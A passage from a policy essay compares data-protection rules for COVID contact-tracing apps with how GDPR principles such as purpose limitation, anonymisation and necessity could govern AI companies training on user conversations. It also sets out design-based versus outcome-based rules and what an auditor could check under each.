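Edwards raised the concern that an employer might insist that staff install an app or show whether it had sent them a warning. Neither a centralised nor a decentralised design could prevent this. In April 2020 she and her colleagues drafted a British bill that would have banned such compulsion and required personal data to be deleted or securely anonymised within 28 days. The British government maintained that existing law was enough, while Italy, Belgium and Australia passed specific protections.

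### Applying the same principles to AI training

The GDPR also covers companies that train models on personal data, but its limits are harder to apply when the purpose is broad. The EDPB could say that a contact-tracing app did not need messages, call logs or location data, because the app only had to warn people about exposure. A company whose purpose is to improve its models can argue that almost any conversation might help, in which case data minimisation restricts very little.

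A narrower purpose would strengthen the principle. The EDPB wanted the purposes of tracing apps to be specific enough to exclude commercial use and law enforcement. An AI company could similarly state that it was collecting conversations to reduce wrong answers about medicines. A regulator could then ask why it had kept conversations about divorce. The company would lose the chance to find unforeseen uses for the data, which is a significant drawback for a general-purpose model.

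A regulator can also rule out a source of data, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission did with private messages extracted through AI agents. This resembles Google's ban on location data in GAEN apps, except that a public authority made the decision.

Removing names does not necessarily take data outside the GDPR. The test in the EDPB's guidelines is whether someone could still single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something new about them. The EDPB also says that only a whole dataset can be anonymous, and that encrypting or otherwise transforming a single record at best pseudonymises it. The guidelines are about location data, but the reasoning seems to fit conversations too. If Alice's hospital letter identified her, it would still be personal data after OpenAI had detached it from her account.

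Developers could find it harder to show that keeping readable user data is "necessary" as private training improves. If a developer can get nearly the same model from data in sealed hardware, it will struggle to justify a store that its staff can read. The French regulator asked the government to regularly study StopCovid's effect on the health strategy, so that officials could decide whether to keep it. To judge necessity, a regulator could similarly ask an AI company to compare models trained with and without readable user data, and to repeat the comparison as the methods improve.

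### Requiring a design or an outcome

A law can require a particular design, such as matching contacts on phones, or an outcome, such as keeping the data from the police. Apple and Google required both. The EDPB and the French regulator mostly set conditions and let governments choose the design.

The two kinds of rule give an outside auditor different things to check:

| Rule | What an auditor could check | What the auditor could miss |
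|---|---|---|
| Design: phones match contacts themselves | The app's code and the data it sends | Data sent by the operating system; later updates |
| Design: companies train on user data only in sealed hardware | The approved program's code, and proof that the hardware is running it | Private text that the finished model reproduces |
| Outcome: nobody uses the data for another purpose | Access logs, contracts and requests from authorities | Copies or access that the logs do not record |
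| Outcome: the model does not reproduce users' conversations | The model's answers to prompts taken from those conversations | Passages that the tests do not try |

An auditor can check a design before anyone hands over data. Outcomes often become visible only later, and checking them can require sensitive information. A test for memorisation, for example, requires the original conversations. A company could run the test in sealed hardware and release only the score, but the auditor would still have to know that the conversations were fairly selected.

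Open code makes both kinds of rule easier to check. The EDPB wanted independent experts to review tracing apps regularly, and the French regulator asked for the code and settings of the central server as well as the app. Publishing the server code does not prove that the server is running it, so an auditor would also need attestation.

Rules about design can also become outdated. Health authorities couldn't properly add up a day's exposure until version 1.6 of GAEN. Parliament would probably take longer to amend a law than Apple and Google took to update their software. A law that required federated learning on phones today would restrict developers to models far smaller than the leading chatbots, even if another method protected users equally well.

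Rules about outcomes leave room for better methods, but they also let a company choose the cheapest method that complies. Lawmakers could combine the two approaches by setting an outcome and accepting certain designs as evidence that a company will achieve it. A developer that trained only in sealed hardware, with limits on memorisation, might face lighter inspection. One that kept readable conversations would have to open its logs and justify its need for those conversations.

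Such a law could still increase the power of companies that supply the approved technology. Google already builds systems for private computation, and a smaller AI developer might have to rent such systems from it or another large competitor. Sharon wants law, professional practice and independent oversight to set conditions before technology companies expand into new areas. For private computation, one condition could require suppliers of sealed hardware to accept any developer's approved program on equal terms.
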